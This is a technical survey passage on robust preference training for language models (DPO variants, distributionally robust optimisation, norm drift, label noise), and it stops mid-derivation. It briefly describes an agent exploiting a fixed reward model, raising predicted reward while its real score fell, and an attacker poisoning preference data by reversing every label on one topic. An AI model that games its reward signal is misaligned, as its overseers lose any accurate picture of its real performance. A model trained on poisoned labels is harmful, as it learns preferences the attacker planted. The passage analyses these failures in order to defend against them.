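Duchi and colleagues show the same difference in a small regression problem. A 15% minority of the points follows a different line from the majority, and only the majority's outcomes are noisy. Ordinary training fits the majority. Joint DRO puts its weight on points with large errors, and most of those errors come from noise in the majority. Marginal DRO finds the minority and fits a line with similar losses on both groups.

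The average loss for each input is hard to estimate. With $n$ inputs and $m$ labels for each, the error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{\min(m,n)}$, so a dataset with one label per input gives no useful guarantee, however large it is. To handle this case, Duchi and colleagues assume that similar inputs have similar expected losses, and they smooth the observed losses across neighbours. With little smoothing, the method becomes joint DRO again. Their guarantee for the smoothed method weakens quickly as the number of dimensions grows, although the method did better in their experiments than the guarantee suggests.

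Marginal DRO also assumes that labels don't depend on who brings the new prompts. Duchi and colleagues consider this reasonable when annotators produce the label from the input. Preference data fits the assumption less well, because annotators who see the same input often disagree. For example, if programmers join the user base and want shorter answers to everything, coding questions become more common and preferences on other prompts change too. Duchi and colleagues extend the method to such hidden factors by bounding their effect on the expected loss.

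### Moving a prompt in embedding space

A Wasserstein ball can also be defined so that only the prompts vary. In the prompt component of TPO, Jian and Yang's method, only the vector $h$ representing the prompt can move, with transport cost $\tfrac12\|h-h'\|^2$.

For each training comparison, TPO takes several gradient steps to find a small movement $\delta$ of the prompt vector that raises the loss. A fixed penalty discourages long movements, and none may exceed $\|\delta\|^2 = 2\rho$. The model then trains on the moved prompt with the same two responses and the same one marked as preferred. TPO's separate allowance for label flips also applies to the moved prompt.

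This is reasonable when the moved vector still represents the same question. "How do I boil an egg?" and "What's the best way to boil an egg?" should lead to the same choice between two recipes. But a small change of wording can reverse the right choice. If a user asks for three French cheeses, a list of French cheeses is better than a list of Italian ones. Changing "French" to "Italian" in the prompt may move its vector very little, yet the French list would still be labeled better.

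Jian and Yang's theoretical set allows a changed prompt to come with response pairs suited to it. In the version they compute, each moved prompt keeps its old pair, so every response pair keeps its original share of the data. If 5% of the pairs consist of code, that share stays at 5% at any radius, so the ball does not contain the rise in coding prompts to 30%. It doesn't contain a new task either, since a new task brings responses that the dataset lacks. Jian and Yang test prompt shift by replacing words with synonyms, a kind of change that this component can represent. Changes in topic shares would have to come from TPO's group weights, with topics as the groups.

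### Responses from a newer model

The responses compared in a DPO dataset usually come from an earlier model, but users see the trained model's responses. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) uses the term "response shift" for a change in the responses to the same prompts, and tests it separately from prompt shift. Response shift can occur whenever a different model writes the responses, including after each training update.

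Response shifts can be very large in KL divergence because the divergence adds up over the tokens of an answer. Suppose the trained model differs from the earlier one by an average of 0.02 nats per token. The divergence is then 6 nats for a 300-token answer and 12 nats for a pair of independent answers of that length. A KL ball with a radius of 12 nats around the population would contain the population restricted to any subset making up about six millionths of it.

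If people's preferences on each pair stay the same, a response shift is harmless under the same conditions as a prompt shift. But coverage is harder to achieve, because training itself changes the responses. A model trained to earn high reward moves towards answers that its reward function scores highly, including those scored highly by mistake. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) therefore argues that reward models should be accurate on situations the agent has never visited. In one of its Atari examples, a new agent trained against a fixed reward model earned increasing predicted reward while its real game score fell sharply.

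None of the robust methods in this section covers such answers. Marginal DRO and the batch weights for DPO use only the responses in the dataset, and TPO's prompt component keeps each pair fixed. The reinforcement learning method of Mandal and colleagues generates new responses, but it relies on the scores of a reward model trained on the old responses.

Developers can reduce the shift by having the current model write new pairs of responses and collecting preferences on them. Jian and Yang did this in one experiment, using a reward model as the annotator. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* points out that a reward model trained on prompts from one domain may have to judge prompts from another, so the annotator can face its own prompt shift.

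## Norms that drift over time

When norms drift, people choose differently between the same two responses to the same prompt, whereas prompt and response shifts leave the preference on each pair unchanged. Norm drift is a conditional preference shift over time, so the probability of a label, $P_t(s \mid x, y_1, y_2)$, depends on the date $t$. All the data is collected before deployment. In the Bradley-Terry model, the reward becomes $r(x,y,t)$, and the preference on a pair drifts when the gap between its two rewards changes.

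*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that two standard methods, DPO and the older two-stage approach, fix their training signal when the data is collected.

### Evidence that judgements drift

Few studies measure drift in preference data, and many of the methods for handling it rely on simulated drift. The largest measurement is in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), which analysed 1,260,967 blind votes on Chatbot Arena from May 2023 to August 2024 and kept only pairs of models whose versions never changed. The share of votes calling both answers bad averaged 17.1%, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Among votes from the same network addresses, it rose by 1.90 points a month, so a change in who was voting doesn't explain the rise.

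In 14 pairs that voters judged often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. For a yes-or-no label, that is a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats.

During 2024, the stronger model won about 66.5% of the votes that picked a winner, with no measurable trend. A stricter standard applied equally to both answers would produce this pattern, because equal changes in reward cancel. DPO trains only on choices between answers, so this kind of drift would barely affect its labels. It could affect which pairs enter the dataset, because a vote against both answers doesn't identify a preferred response. A stable average can also hide opposite changes on particular topics. The stronger model's share fell in 2023, when there were few votes.

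Evidence on changing public norms is less direct. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on hate speech, where language changes quickly with social and cultural shifts. Tests that took time into account gave different results from static ones, but this difference doesn't measure how far preferences between two responses moved. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) describes adapting language models to changing norms as underexplored.

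Asking the same people the same questions again is another way to measure drift, but answers can also change because of noise. For *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Participants changed their answers to repeated comparisons 6–20% of the time. A person with a constant 90% chance of choosing patient A would choose patient B about 10% of the time without any drift.

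There was also some evidence of real change. Models fitted to a person's separate sessions agreed slightly less as the time between sessions grew. For the least stable participants, the errors of a model trained on one session increased over later questions in three of four tests.

Some answers may not reflect a lasting preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of harm on 18.6% of prompts. A developer comparing two batches of such labels could mistake a change in the number of inconsistent annotators for a change in norms.

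### Changing criteria and guidelines

Annotators can change their criteria within a single task. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls this criteria drift, and compares it to teachers who revise their marking scheme as they see more students' mistakes. *RubricCraft* (2026) adds that some criteria exist only in relation to the outputs people have seen. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), participants added criteria about formatting and readability after reading outputs. The study does not determine whether their standards had changed or they were reacting to those particular outputs.

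This kind of drift depends more on how many judgements an annotator has already made than on the date. Two annotators working on the same day may apply different criteria because one is on their tenth comparison and the other on their thousandth.

Few studies measure how revised guidelines or model specifications change preference labels. The closest substitute is to give an AI judge new instructions. *Who Drifted* (2026) imitates a silent change of scoring policy by telling the same judge to reserve the top score for flawless work and to choose the lower score when unsure. Two answers that used to score 4 and 3 might then both score 3, turning a preference into a tie.

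A developer who revises a guideline knows when it changed and which answers the change concerns, so relabelling the affected pairs is more precise than protecting against every change within some radius.

### Gradual drift, reversals and new questions

If every reward gap moves by at most 1, the $d^2/8$ bound implies that a KL ball around the population needs a radius of at most 0.125 nats to include the change. The bound grows with the square of the change. If gaps move by 0.1 a month in a constant direction, the required radius is at most 0.18 nats after one year and 0.72 after two. A developer who updates the model twice as often therefore needs about a quarter of the radius.

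Reversals of strong preferences cost much more, as the table shows.

| Change in preference | KL if every pair changes (nats) | KL if 5% of pairs change (nats) | Labels to flip on a changed pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 to 73–27 | 0.11 | 0.006 | 23% |
| 90–10 to 10–90 | 1.76 | 0.09 | 80% |
| 99–1 to 1–99 | 4.50 | 0.23 | 98% |
| 100–0 to 0–100 | infinite | infinite | 100% |

A near-unanimous reversal requires about four times as many label flips as the gradual change in the first row, but its KL divergence is about 40 times as large. If the reversal affects only 5% of pairs, a KL ball with a radius of 0.23 nats is large enough to include it. By the $-\ln p$ rule, that ball also includes the distribution obtained by keeping any 80% of the population and dropping the rest.

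No KL ball, whether centered on the dataset or the population, contains a distribution that puts probability on questions that did not exist during data collection. A Wasserstein ball can reach a new question by moving probability to it from an old one, but the old label moves too unless the transport plan also flips it, which adds to the distance. The distance does not indicate which label people will choose once they have formed an opinion.

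### Recentring on recent data

If a new norm appears only in the newest 10% of the data, the KL divergence of that 10% from the full dataset is 2.3 nats. Instead of using a radius that large, a developer can move the centre of the ball towards the new norm by giving recent comparisons more weight before choosing a radius. The table applies this weighting to 10,000 comparisons.

| Weight on the newest 10% | Radius needed to reach them (nats) | Effective sample size |
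|---|---|---|
| 10% (equal weights) | 2.30 | 10,000 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 3,600 |
| 80% | 0.22 | 1,550 |
| 100% | 0 | 1,000 |

The smaller radius excludes many irrelevant distributions, but the estimate becomes noisier. Recentring also doesn't add missing labels.

*InitGen* (2026) uses the simplest form of recentring in a system that suggests opening questions to users of an assistant. Its developers periodically retrain the system on a rolling window of recent feedback.

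The latest judgements aren't always the best ones to follow. Many of the more stable participants in the kidney study relied on fewer patient features in later sessions. Keswani and colleagues suggest that they may have settled on what mattered to them, or may have been tired. Recentring on the later choices would be appropriate if they had settled and harmful if they were tired, but the choices alone don't show which explanation is right.

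### Non-stationary DPO

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, build recentring into DPO. Their method, NS-DPO, multiplies the loss of each comparison by a discount that depends on its age:

$$\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\ell_i, \qquad 0<\gamma<1,$$

where $t_i$ is the period of comparison $i$ and $T$ is the present. With 100 equally large past periods and $\gamma = 0.95$, the newest ten periods hold 40% of the weight. A KL ball around the discounted data then needs a radius of 0.91 nats to reach them. NS-DPO itself uses no ball and no worst case, only the new centre.

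The theory assumes rewards that are linear in a list of $d$ features, with weights $\theta_t$ that change over time. It doesn't specify how they change, but limits the total movement to a known budget:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\|\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\|_2 \le B_T.$$

Son and colleagues prove that, with a suitable discount, the trained policy's expected reward falls short of that of the best policy for present preferences by at most order $d\,B_T^{1/2}n^{-1/4}$, ignoring logarithms. The proof also requires data from every period and enough variety in the responses.

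The bound shrinks only if total drift $B_T$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{n}$. If comparisons arrive at a steady rate and norms move at a steady speed, $B_T$ grows in proportion to $n$, and the bound gets larger as data accumulate. The guarantee therefore suits norms that change for a while and then settle.

In the synthetic test of NS-DPO, the preference weights stay fixed for 33 periods, rotate to a new direction over the next 33, and then stay fixed again. Each of the 100 periods has 20 comparisons, and the models are tested in period 101. NS-DPO kept its accuracy above 80% for discounts from 0.5 to 0.97, while plain DPO did worst. The weights move by about 3.14 in total, so the discount recommended by the theory is about 0.94. Training on only the newest 33 periods eventually worked about as well as NS-DPO but needed more training steps.

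Son and colleagues also fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on three datasets with simulated drift:

| Simulated change | Result |
|---|---|
| Survey opinions move gradually from the US to Germany, Japan or Brazil | NS-DPO above 60% accuracy, standard methods around 55% |
| Labels switch suddenly from one reward model to another | NS-DPO ahead by up to 20 points, most when the switch is large and recent |
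| Labels move gradually from helpfulness to safety | NS-DPO more than 10 points ahead of DPO |

In the second dataset, the latest switch happened at period 81, so 20% of the data followed the new reward model. With $\gamma = 0.95$, those comparisons get 65% of the weight. On pairs where the two reward models disagree, discounting therefore turns the new preference from a minority into a majority. Without drift, NS-DPO matched plain DPO.

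In the tests with a sudden switch from helpfulness to safety, the experimenters used the date of the switch to choose the discount. A developer who doesn't know the date couldn't do this. Their formula leaves the older preferences with roughly 1% of the weight. The survey dataset simulates drift by blending answers from two countries, but a change in the mix of annotators would produce the same effect. In all three datasets, the newest training data match or nearly match the preferences used in the test. The results support using NS-DPO to learn present norms from old data, but the experiments don't test whether it protects against later changes.

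### Work since non-stationary DPO

*ATLAS* (2026) updates the reference model as well as the policy. In its simplified theory, a fixed reference can cause errors to build up steadily under drift, while regular updates keep the average error falling. The paper says this analysis doesn't capture full language-model training. *Nonstationary Generalized Linear Bandits with Discounted Online Mirror Descent* (2026) continues the work on discounted estimation that NS-DPO borrows from, in a setting where the learner keeps receiving feedback.

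*Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes a continual alignment objective that combines current preferences with a penalty for departing from earlier aligned behaviour. The penalty can preserve behaviour that developers have already checked, but it also slows the move to a new norm if it covers the behaviour that needs to change.

Old data can be unsuitable even when preferences haven't changed. *StalePO* (2026) studies translation systems trained on corrections to the output of earlier systems, where plain DPO brought almost no improvement. This is a response shift, because the old corrections may still be right but address mistakes that the new system no longer makes. Discounting by date treats these corrections the same as data that reflects outdated norms.

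### Bounding how far rewards can move

The budget in NS-DPO suggests an ambiguity set for future drift. Research on changing rewards calls the summed movement of the weights the path length, as in *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions* (2026). Suppose the weights can move by at most $b$ per period and the model will be in use for $h$ periods after the data end. The possible weights are then

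$$\mathcal{U} = \{\theta : \|\theta-\theta_T\|_2 \le hb\}.$$

If two responses differ by the feature vector $v$, the reward gap between them can move by at most $hb\|v\|$. If prompts and responses stay the same and every such vector has length at most 1, the resulting label distributions all lie within $(hb)^2/8$ nats of the present population.

This set is much smaller than the KL ball that contains it, because preferences on related pairs have to change together. If people come to value short answers more, the change affects every pair in which one answer is shorter, whether the subject is cooking or tax. The KL ball also allows the preference for short answers to strengthen on half of these pairs and weaken on the rest.

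Suppose there are ten features, and each pair of responses differs by one unit in exactly one of them. The pairs are spread evenly over the features, and every reward gap and DPO margin is 2.20. If each gap could fall by 1 independently, the average loss would rise by up to 0.29. If instead the vector of ten reward weights could move a Euclidean distance of at most 1, the worst case would lower each weight by 0.32 and raise the average loss by 0.07.

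Some measured drift is partly shared across models. For each model, Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly change in harshness from other models' pairs and subtracted it from that model's results. This reduced the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. But the result concerns votes against both answers, so it doesn't establish that reward gaps move together.

A limit on change per period excludes sudden reversals unless the limit is large. At 0.1 a month, a reversal from 99–1 to 1–99 would take 92 months, because the reward gap has to move by 9.2. NS-DPO limits total change instead, and all of it can happen in one period, so NS-DPO can represent a sudden reversal if its budget is large enough.

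Neither version specifies which way norms will drift. For a pair with a gap of 2.20 that may move by 1 either way, robust training lowers the margin to 1.20. This reduces the loss from 0.62 to 0.54 if the preference weakens by 1, but raises it from 0.33 to 0.38 if the preference stays the same and from 0.19 to 0.31 if it strengthens by 1. Past data can suggest a direction, but norms may stop moving or reverse. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes ProgressGym, a project that studies how historical moral data can guide future decisions.

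The developer must also assume the size of future drift, because no deployment labels exist when $b$ is chosen. The set covers only changes in how people value the listed features. If users start to care about something the features don't record, such as whether an answer discloses a commercial interest, changing the existing weights can't represent the new norm.

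## Label noise

A noisy label never matched the preference it was meant to record, whereas a label outdated by norm drift recorded a real preference when the annotator gave it. Label noise therefore corrupts the distribution at the centre of the ball, and the target is the clean distribution that the same annotators would have produced without errors.

### Random flips, hard pairs, poisoning and real disagreement

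In the switching model of Kim and colleagues, every label has the same probability $\epsilon$ of being reversed. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) makes the same assumption.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, think a uniform error rate is unrealistic and expect more errors on pairs that are hard to judge. Some evidence supports them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 74% of the time if they had first called it much better, but 59% if they had called it slightly better. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), human annotators compared corrections of grammatical errors. They reached a consensus on 62% of the pairs on which three AI judges had agreed, and on 38% of those on which the judges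 had split. Some of this inconsistency is not error, because the Bradley-Terry model already predicts that labels on close pairs will split almost evenly.

An attacker can poison the data by deliberately reversing labels, and can concentrate the reversals on one topic. Suppose an attacker reverses every label on a topic that makes up 1% of the data. The overall error rate is 1%, but the dataset has no correct labels on that topic. A KL ball around the dataset includes a version without the topic at a radius of about 0.01 nats, but it doesn't include the correctly labeled dataset at any radius. An order-1 Wasserstein ball includes the correctly labeled dataset at a radius of $0.01k$, where $k$ is the label-flip cost.

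Conflicting labels can also all be correct. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) uses "noise" only for unwanted variation, such as variation from inattention or unclear guidelines, and treats disagreement rooted in beliefs and experience as signal. Kim and colleagues, however, list human subjectivity as a source of noise, and Jian and Yang use the same component of their method to handle both noisy and pluralistic feedback.

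### Measured agreement

If we assume that every disagreement is a random error, we can convert an agreement rate into a flip rate $\epsilon$. Two labels then agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability $1 - 2\epsilon(1-\epsilon)$.

*TaP* (2025) measured agreement between people on 300 pairs of model responses, with ties allowed, and *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) asked people which of two arguments was more persuasive. *Skywork-Reward-V2* had people without AI tools relabel pairs whose labels other people had already verified.

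| Comparison | Agreement | Implied flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, model responses (*TaP*) | about 80% | 11% |
| Same person after three days (*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*) | 68% | 20% |
| Two people, persuasiveness (*STATe-of-Thoughts*) | 56% | 33% |
| People and verified labels, objective pairs (*Skywork-Reward-V2*) | 81% | 19% |
| People and verified labels, subjective pairs (*Skywork-Reward-V2*) | 76% | 24% |

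The last two rates are accurate only if the verified labels are correct. Other studies report agreement on scales that correct for chance. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three raters judged each of 400 comparisons of dementia-care dialogue and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

The noise rates implied by annotator agreement are too high wherever people really disagree. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) attributes fewer than a quarter of the disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 to pure annotation error. But agreement rates miss any mistake that annotators share.

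AI judges make some systematic errors. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) found that three AI judges agreed with people about 70% of the time and with each other about 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the response shown second more than 60% of the time, while people chose it almost exactly 50%. Its labels must therefore differ from the human ones on at least 10% of pairs. Because the researchers randomized the order, this bias doesn't favour any particular kind of content.

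### A ball that contains the clean distribution

Suppose everyone agrees on every pair, but 20% of the labels are wrong at random. The clean distribution is the noisy one restricted to correct labels, so its KL divergence from the noisy distribution is $-\ln 0.8 = 0.22$ nats. If people sometimes disagree, the divergence is smaller. For example, a true 90–10 split becomes 74–26 when 20% of the labels are flipped, and the divergence on that pair is 0.08 nats.

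A KL ball around a dataset of 10,000 such comparisons doesn't contain the fully corrected dataset, because 2,000 of the corrected labels don't appear in the original. But a ball with a radius of 0.22 nats does contain the distribution that puts equal weight on the 8,000 correct comparisons and none on the rest. Since the flips were random, those 8,000 are representative of the clean population, so a KL ball can represent this shift more easily than most of the others.

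Training against this ball nevertheless fails. A model that has learned the correct preferences has a higher loss on the wrong labels, so the worst case gives them more weight. Raising their share from 20% to 50% costs

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.2} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.8} = 0.22 \text{ nats},$$

which is exactly the radius needed to contain the clean distribution. When half the labels are wrong, they carry no information about which response is better, and exact robust training sets the margin to zero.

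The table repeats the calculation for other error rates, for a model with the same margin on every pair.

| Wrong labels | Radius that contains the clean distribution (nats) | Wrong labels in the worst case | Plain DPO margin | Robust margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 13% | 2.94 | 1.87 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 26% | 2.20 | 1.04 |
| 20% | 0.22 | 50% | 1.39 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.36 | 71% | 0.85 | 0 |

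If the ball contains the clean distribution, the clean loss is still guaranteed to be no higher than the worst-case loss. With 20% wrong labels, both are 0.69 for the robust model. Plain DPO has no such guarantee, but its clean loss is lower, at 0.22.

A Wasserstein ball has a milder version of the same problem. If only labels can move, an order-1 ball of radius $0.2k$ contains the fully corrected dataset. The worst case in the same ball reverses correct labels, which raises the share of wrong labels to 40%. The robust margin is then 0.41, and the clean loss is 0.51.

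KLDPO, the KL method of Xu and colleagues, can give the wrong labels half the weight early in training. With $\beta$ and the temperature $\tau$ both at 0.01, this happens once training has raised the odds of the correct response fourfold.

### rDPO: correcting for a known flip rate

Chowdhury and colleagues correct the loss instead of preparing for a worst case. Their method, rDPO, uses a loss $L$ whose average over random flips equals the clean DPO loss $\ell$. For a clean label $s$, this requires

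$$(1-\epsilon)L(s)+\epsilon L(-s)=\ell(s), \qquad (1-\epsilon)L(-s)+\epsilon L(s)=\ell(-s).$$

Multiplying the first equation by $1-\epsilon$ and the second by $\epsilon$, then subtracting, eliminates $L(-s)$. The left side becomes $(1-2\epsilon)L(s)$, so the loss for an observed label $\tilde s$ is

$$L(\tilde s)=\frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\ell(\tilde s)-\epsilon\,\ell(-\tilde s)}{1-2\epsilon} = \ell(\tilde s)-\frac{\epsilon}{1-2\epsilon}\,\tilde s\,m.$$

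The second form holds because reversing a label changes the DPO loss by exactly the margin $m$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$ and a margin of 1.39, the corrected loss is −0.24 on a correct label and 2.07 on a wrong one. The average over 80% correct and 20% wrong labels is 0.22, which equals the clean loss.

When the model agrees with the label, Jian and Yang's worst case over label flips adds a multiple of the margin to the DPO loss, whereas rDPO subtracts one. Conservative DPO (cDPO), an earlier method by Mitchell, also adds one. It replaces each label with a mixture of $1-\epsilon$ of that label and $\epsilon$ of its opposite, which gives the loss $\ell(\tilde s) + \epsilon\,\tilde s\,m$. In the example with 20% wrong labels, the best margin is 0.75 for cDPO and 1.39 for plain DPO. For rDPO it has no upper limit, which is correct because the clean preferences are unanimous.

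Chowdhury and colleagues compared rDPO, DPO and cDPO on film reviews, flipping 40% of the labels at random. After 1,000 training steps, the mean reward was 0.99 for rDPO, 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for cDPO. The noise matched rDPO's assumption exactly, and they had removed close pairs before adding it.

The correction becomes unusable as the flip rate approaches one half, where the labels carry no information and the denominator $1-2\epsilon$ is zero. Chowdhury and colleagues prove an error bound that grows with $1/(1-2\epsilon)$, so the amount of data needed to reach a given error grows with the square of that factor.

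| Flip rate | Multiplier on the error bound | Multiplier on the data needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 1.67 | 2.8 |
| 40% | 5 | 25 |
| 45% | 10 | 100 |
| 49% | 50 | 2,500 |

An error in the assumed flip rate also matters more when the true rate is near one half. The theory assumes that the developer knows the rate, but in practice Chowdhury and colleagues tune it by cross-validation. If a share $q$ of the observed labels favor a response and the developer assumes a flip rate of $\epsilon$, the clean share implied by rDPO is $(q-\epsilon)/(1-2\epsilon)$. Suppose the true clean share is 0.9. If 10% of labels flip and the developer assumes 15%, the implied share is 0.96. If 40% flip and the developer assumes 45%, the implied share is 1.3, which isn't a probability, and the loss has no minimum.

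Uneven noise causes errors even when the average flip rate is right. Suppose everyone agrees on the harder half of the pairs, but 40% of those labels flip, while none flip on the other half. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the correct average, rDPO infers a clean share of 0.67 on the hard pairs instead of 1.

Xu, Ye and colleagues estimate a separate flip rate for each pair from the lengths of the responses, their predictability under the model, and the model's rewards for them. Their method ignores a label if the estimated rate is one half and reverses its effect if the rate is higher. But it estimates the flip rates and the preferences from the same labels. If 74% of the observed labels favor one response, the share without noise could be 90% with 20% of labels flipped, 100% with 26% flipped, or 74% with none flipped. The method has to rely on its assumptions about which features predict errors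 to choose between these explanations.

### Dr. DPO and the sign of the exponential

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, handle flipped labels without estimating a flip rate. Their method, Dr. DPO, also uses a KL ball around the dataset, but it looks for the distribution $Q$ in the ball that maximizes the expected log-likelihood, $\mathbb{E}_Q[-\ell]$. The resulting weights are

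$$w_i \propto e^{-\ell_i/\beta'},$$

where $\beta'$ is a temperature. KLDPO's weights are proportional to $e^{+\ell_i/\tau}$, so the two methods have opposite signs. KLDPO trains on the worst case in the ball and Dr. DPO on the best case.

Wu and colleagues call their weights a "worst-case distribution", but their example contradicts this. It has one correct comparison with a loss of 0.1 and one flipped comparison with a loss of 1.0. At $\beta' = 0.1$, Dr. DPO multiplies the weight of the correct comparison by 2.0 and the weight of the flipped one by almost zero. KLDPO at the same temperature would swap these weights.

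They also state that, with enough data, the Dr. DPO loss is an upper bound on the loss under a distribution in the ball, which they interpret as the one with correct rankings. The bound can't hold for every distribution in the ball. With 20% wrong labels, a margin of 1.39 and $\beta' = 1$, the Dr. DPO loss is 0.39. That is above the clean loss of 0.22 but below the loss of 0.92 under the distribution with half its labels wrong, which is in the same ball.

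Dr. DPO increases the model's confidence in the majority label. When $\beta'$ is above 1 and a share $q$ of the labels favours one response, the best margin is

$$\frac{\beta'}{\beta'-1}\,\log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

At $\beta' = 2$, this margin is twice the plain DPO margin. At the default $\beta' = 1$, any majority makes the margin grow without limit.

Wu and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF and measured how often it ranked held-out pairs correctly.

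| Labels flipped in training | DPO | rDPO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| 20% | 61.3% | 62.5% | 64.2% |
| 40% | 55.2% | 57.1% | 58.8% |

Dr. DPO was the most accurate at every noise level. The researchers attribute its advantage with no added label flips to errors already in the dataset. Accuracy can't confirm this explanation, because it doesn't penalize a model for being too confident in the majority's choice. GPT-4's judgments are harder to interpret. It preferred Dr. DPO's answers to the dataset's preferred responses 56.7% of the time with no added flips and 61.7% of the time with 40% of labels flipped, although more noise should not improve a model.

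Dr. DPO depends on wrong labels having high losses. But if an attacker reverses every label on a topic, the model can learn the reversed preference, and the poisoned comparisons then have low losses.

### Why the loss can't identify mistakes

The DPO loss depends only on the margin and the label. On a contested pair with a margin of 2.20, a label for group B's choice has a loss of 2.30, whether a member of group B gave it sincerely or a member of group A clicked the wrong button. Any method that weights comparisons by their loss alone must give the two labels the same weight.

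The table shows what KLDPO and Dr. DPO do to the less common label when both temperatures are 1 and the margin is the one plain DPO learns.

| Less common label | Share in the data | Share under KLDPO | Share under Dr. DPO | Share in the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes on pairs where everyone agrees | 20% | 50% | 6% | 0% |
| Group B's choice on contested pairs | 10% | 50% | 1% | 50% |

KLDPO handles group B's labels correctly but not the mistaken ones. Dr. DPO handles the mistakes correctly but wrongly discounts group B's labels, and rDPO has the same weakness. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, rDPO treats group B's 10% of the labels on contested pairs as flips, so it estimates that everyone prefers group A's choice.

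*When Preferences Diverge* (2025), which studies image generators, deliberately counts noisy labels among minority preferences and corrects both towards the general public's preferences. This suits a developer who wants to serve majority taste, but not one who expects the minority to grow.

### Repeated labels, identifiers and audits

As in the college-admissions example, even with unlimited anonymous labels we can't tell random choice from a lasting split between groups. Saravanan, Salla and Kota prove this for forced choices in general in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026). They also allow for a third case, in which nobody has a preference but the interface forces a choice.

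Asking the same person to label a pair twice separates random choice from lasting disagreement between people. Suppose labels on a pair split 90–10. Two labels from different people then disagree 18% of the time, whatever the cause of the split. Two labels from the same person also disagree 18% of the time if everyone has the same preference and makes random errors 10% of the time, but they never disagree if the split comes from two groups with fixed preferences. Saravanan and colleagues show that lasting disagreement can be measured by subtracting the disagreement rate for repeated labels from the same person from the rate for labels from different people. Letting people abstain shows how many have no preference.

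The method assumes that a person's second answer doesn't depend on remembering the first. It also needs a lot of data to classify a single pair. If the true values are 0.1 away from the thresholds for deciding what to do, the guarantee requires about 15,000 repeated judgements for 95% confidence, so a developer would have to pool results across similar pairs.

Annotator identifiers help because a preference recurs across a person's labels. In the running example, a group B annotator who judges 100 pairs would choose against group A's preferences about 30 times, always on contested pairs. A group A annotator with a 10% error rate would do so about 10 times, on pairs of every kind. *NUTMEG* (2025) uses such information in a statistical model that gives each subpopulation its own true labels and separately estimates whether an annotator is answering carelessly.

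Repeats and identifiers can't distinguish a consistent mistake from a lasting preference. An annotator who misunderstands the guidelines may give the same wrong answer every time. Finding such mistakes requires auditing the reasons for a label or checking it against other information. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) removes comparisons in which the preferred response has a lower quality grade than the rejected one, since the two judgements contradict each other.

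*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines a hate-speech dataset whose annotators highlighted the words behind their labels. When annotators disagreed about whether a post's language was hateful or offensive, those who chose different labels highlighted much the same words. Their average overlap was 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.57 for those who chose the same label. This is evidence against careless reading as the main cause of disagreement, although it doesn't rule out all errors.

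An audit can also estimate the flip rate that rDPO needs. If 20% of the labels are wrong, checking 400 randomly chosen comparisons would estimate the rate to within about 4 percentage points. Checking 400 per topic would also show whether the errors are concentrated in certain topics.

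## Group-based, label-only and layered ambiguity sets

A KL ball lets every comparison gain or lose weight independently of the others. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) proved that in classification, under certain conditions, this freedom makes robust training return the same classifier as ordinary training. They proposed letting only the proportions of groups change.

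### Whether the classification result applies to DPO

Their first theorem concerns the error rate, the share of labels that a model predicts wrongly. The worst-case distribution in a KL ball puts more weight on the errors, and how much more depends on how common the errors are, not on where they occur. With a radius of 0.15 nats, an error rate of 10% can rise to 30%, and an error rate of 20% can rise to 44%. The model with fewer errors in training therefore has the lower worst-case error rate, unless both reach 100%. A developer who compares models by their worst-case accuracy over such a ball will choose the one with the best ordinary accuracy.

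The second theorem, on training, assumes that the model can give any output for each input, that training uses the true distribution, and that the loss belongs to a class that includes the logistic loss. Under these assumptions, the robust classifier predicts the more probable label for every input, as the ordinary classifier does.

DPO's loss is logistic, so under the same assumptions a KL ball never reverses a preference that plain DPO would learn. We can also calculate how much it weakens the preference. The worst-case weights are proportional to $e^{\ell/\tau}$, and exact robust training at temperature $\tau$ minimizes the average of this quantity. If a share $q$ of annotators prefers the first response, the average on that pair is

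$$q\,(1+e^{-m})^{1/\tau} + (1-q)\,(1+e^{m})^{1/\tau},$$

which is lowest at

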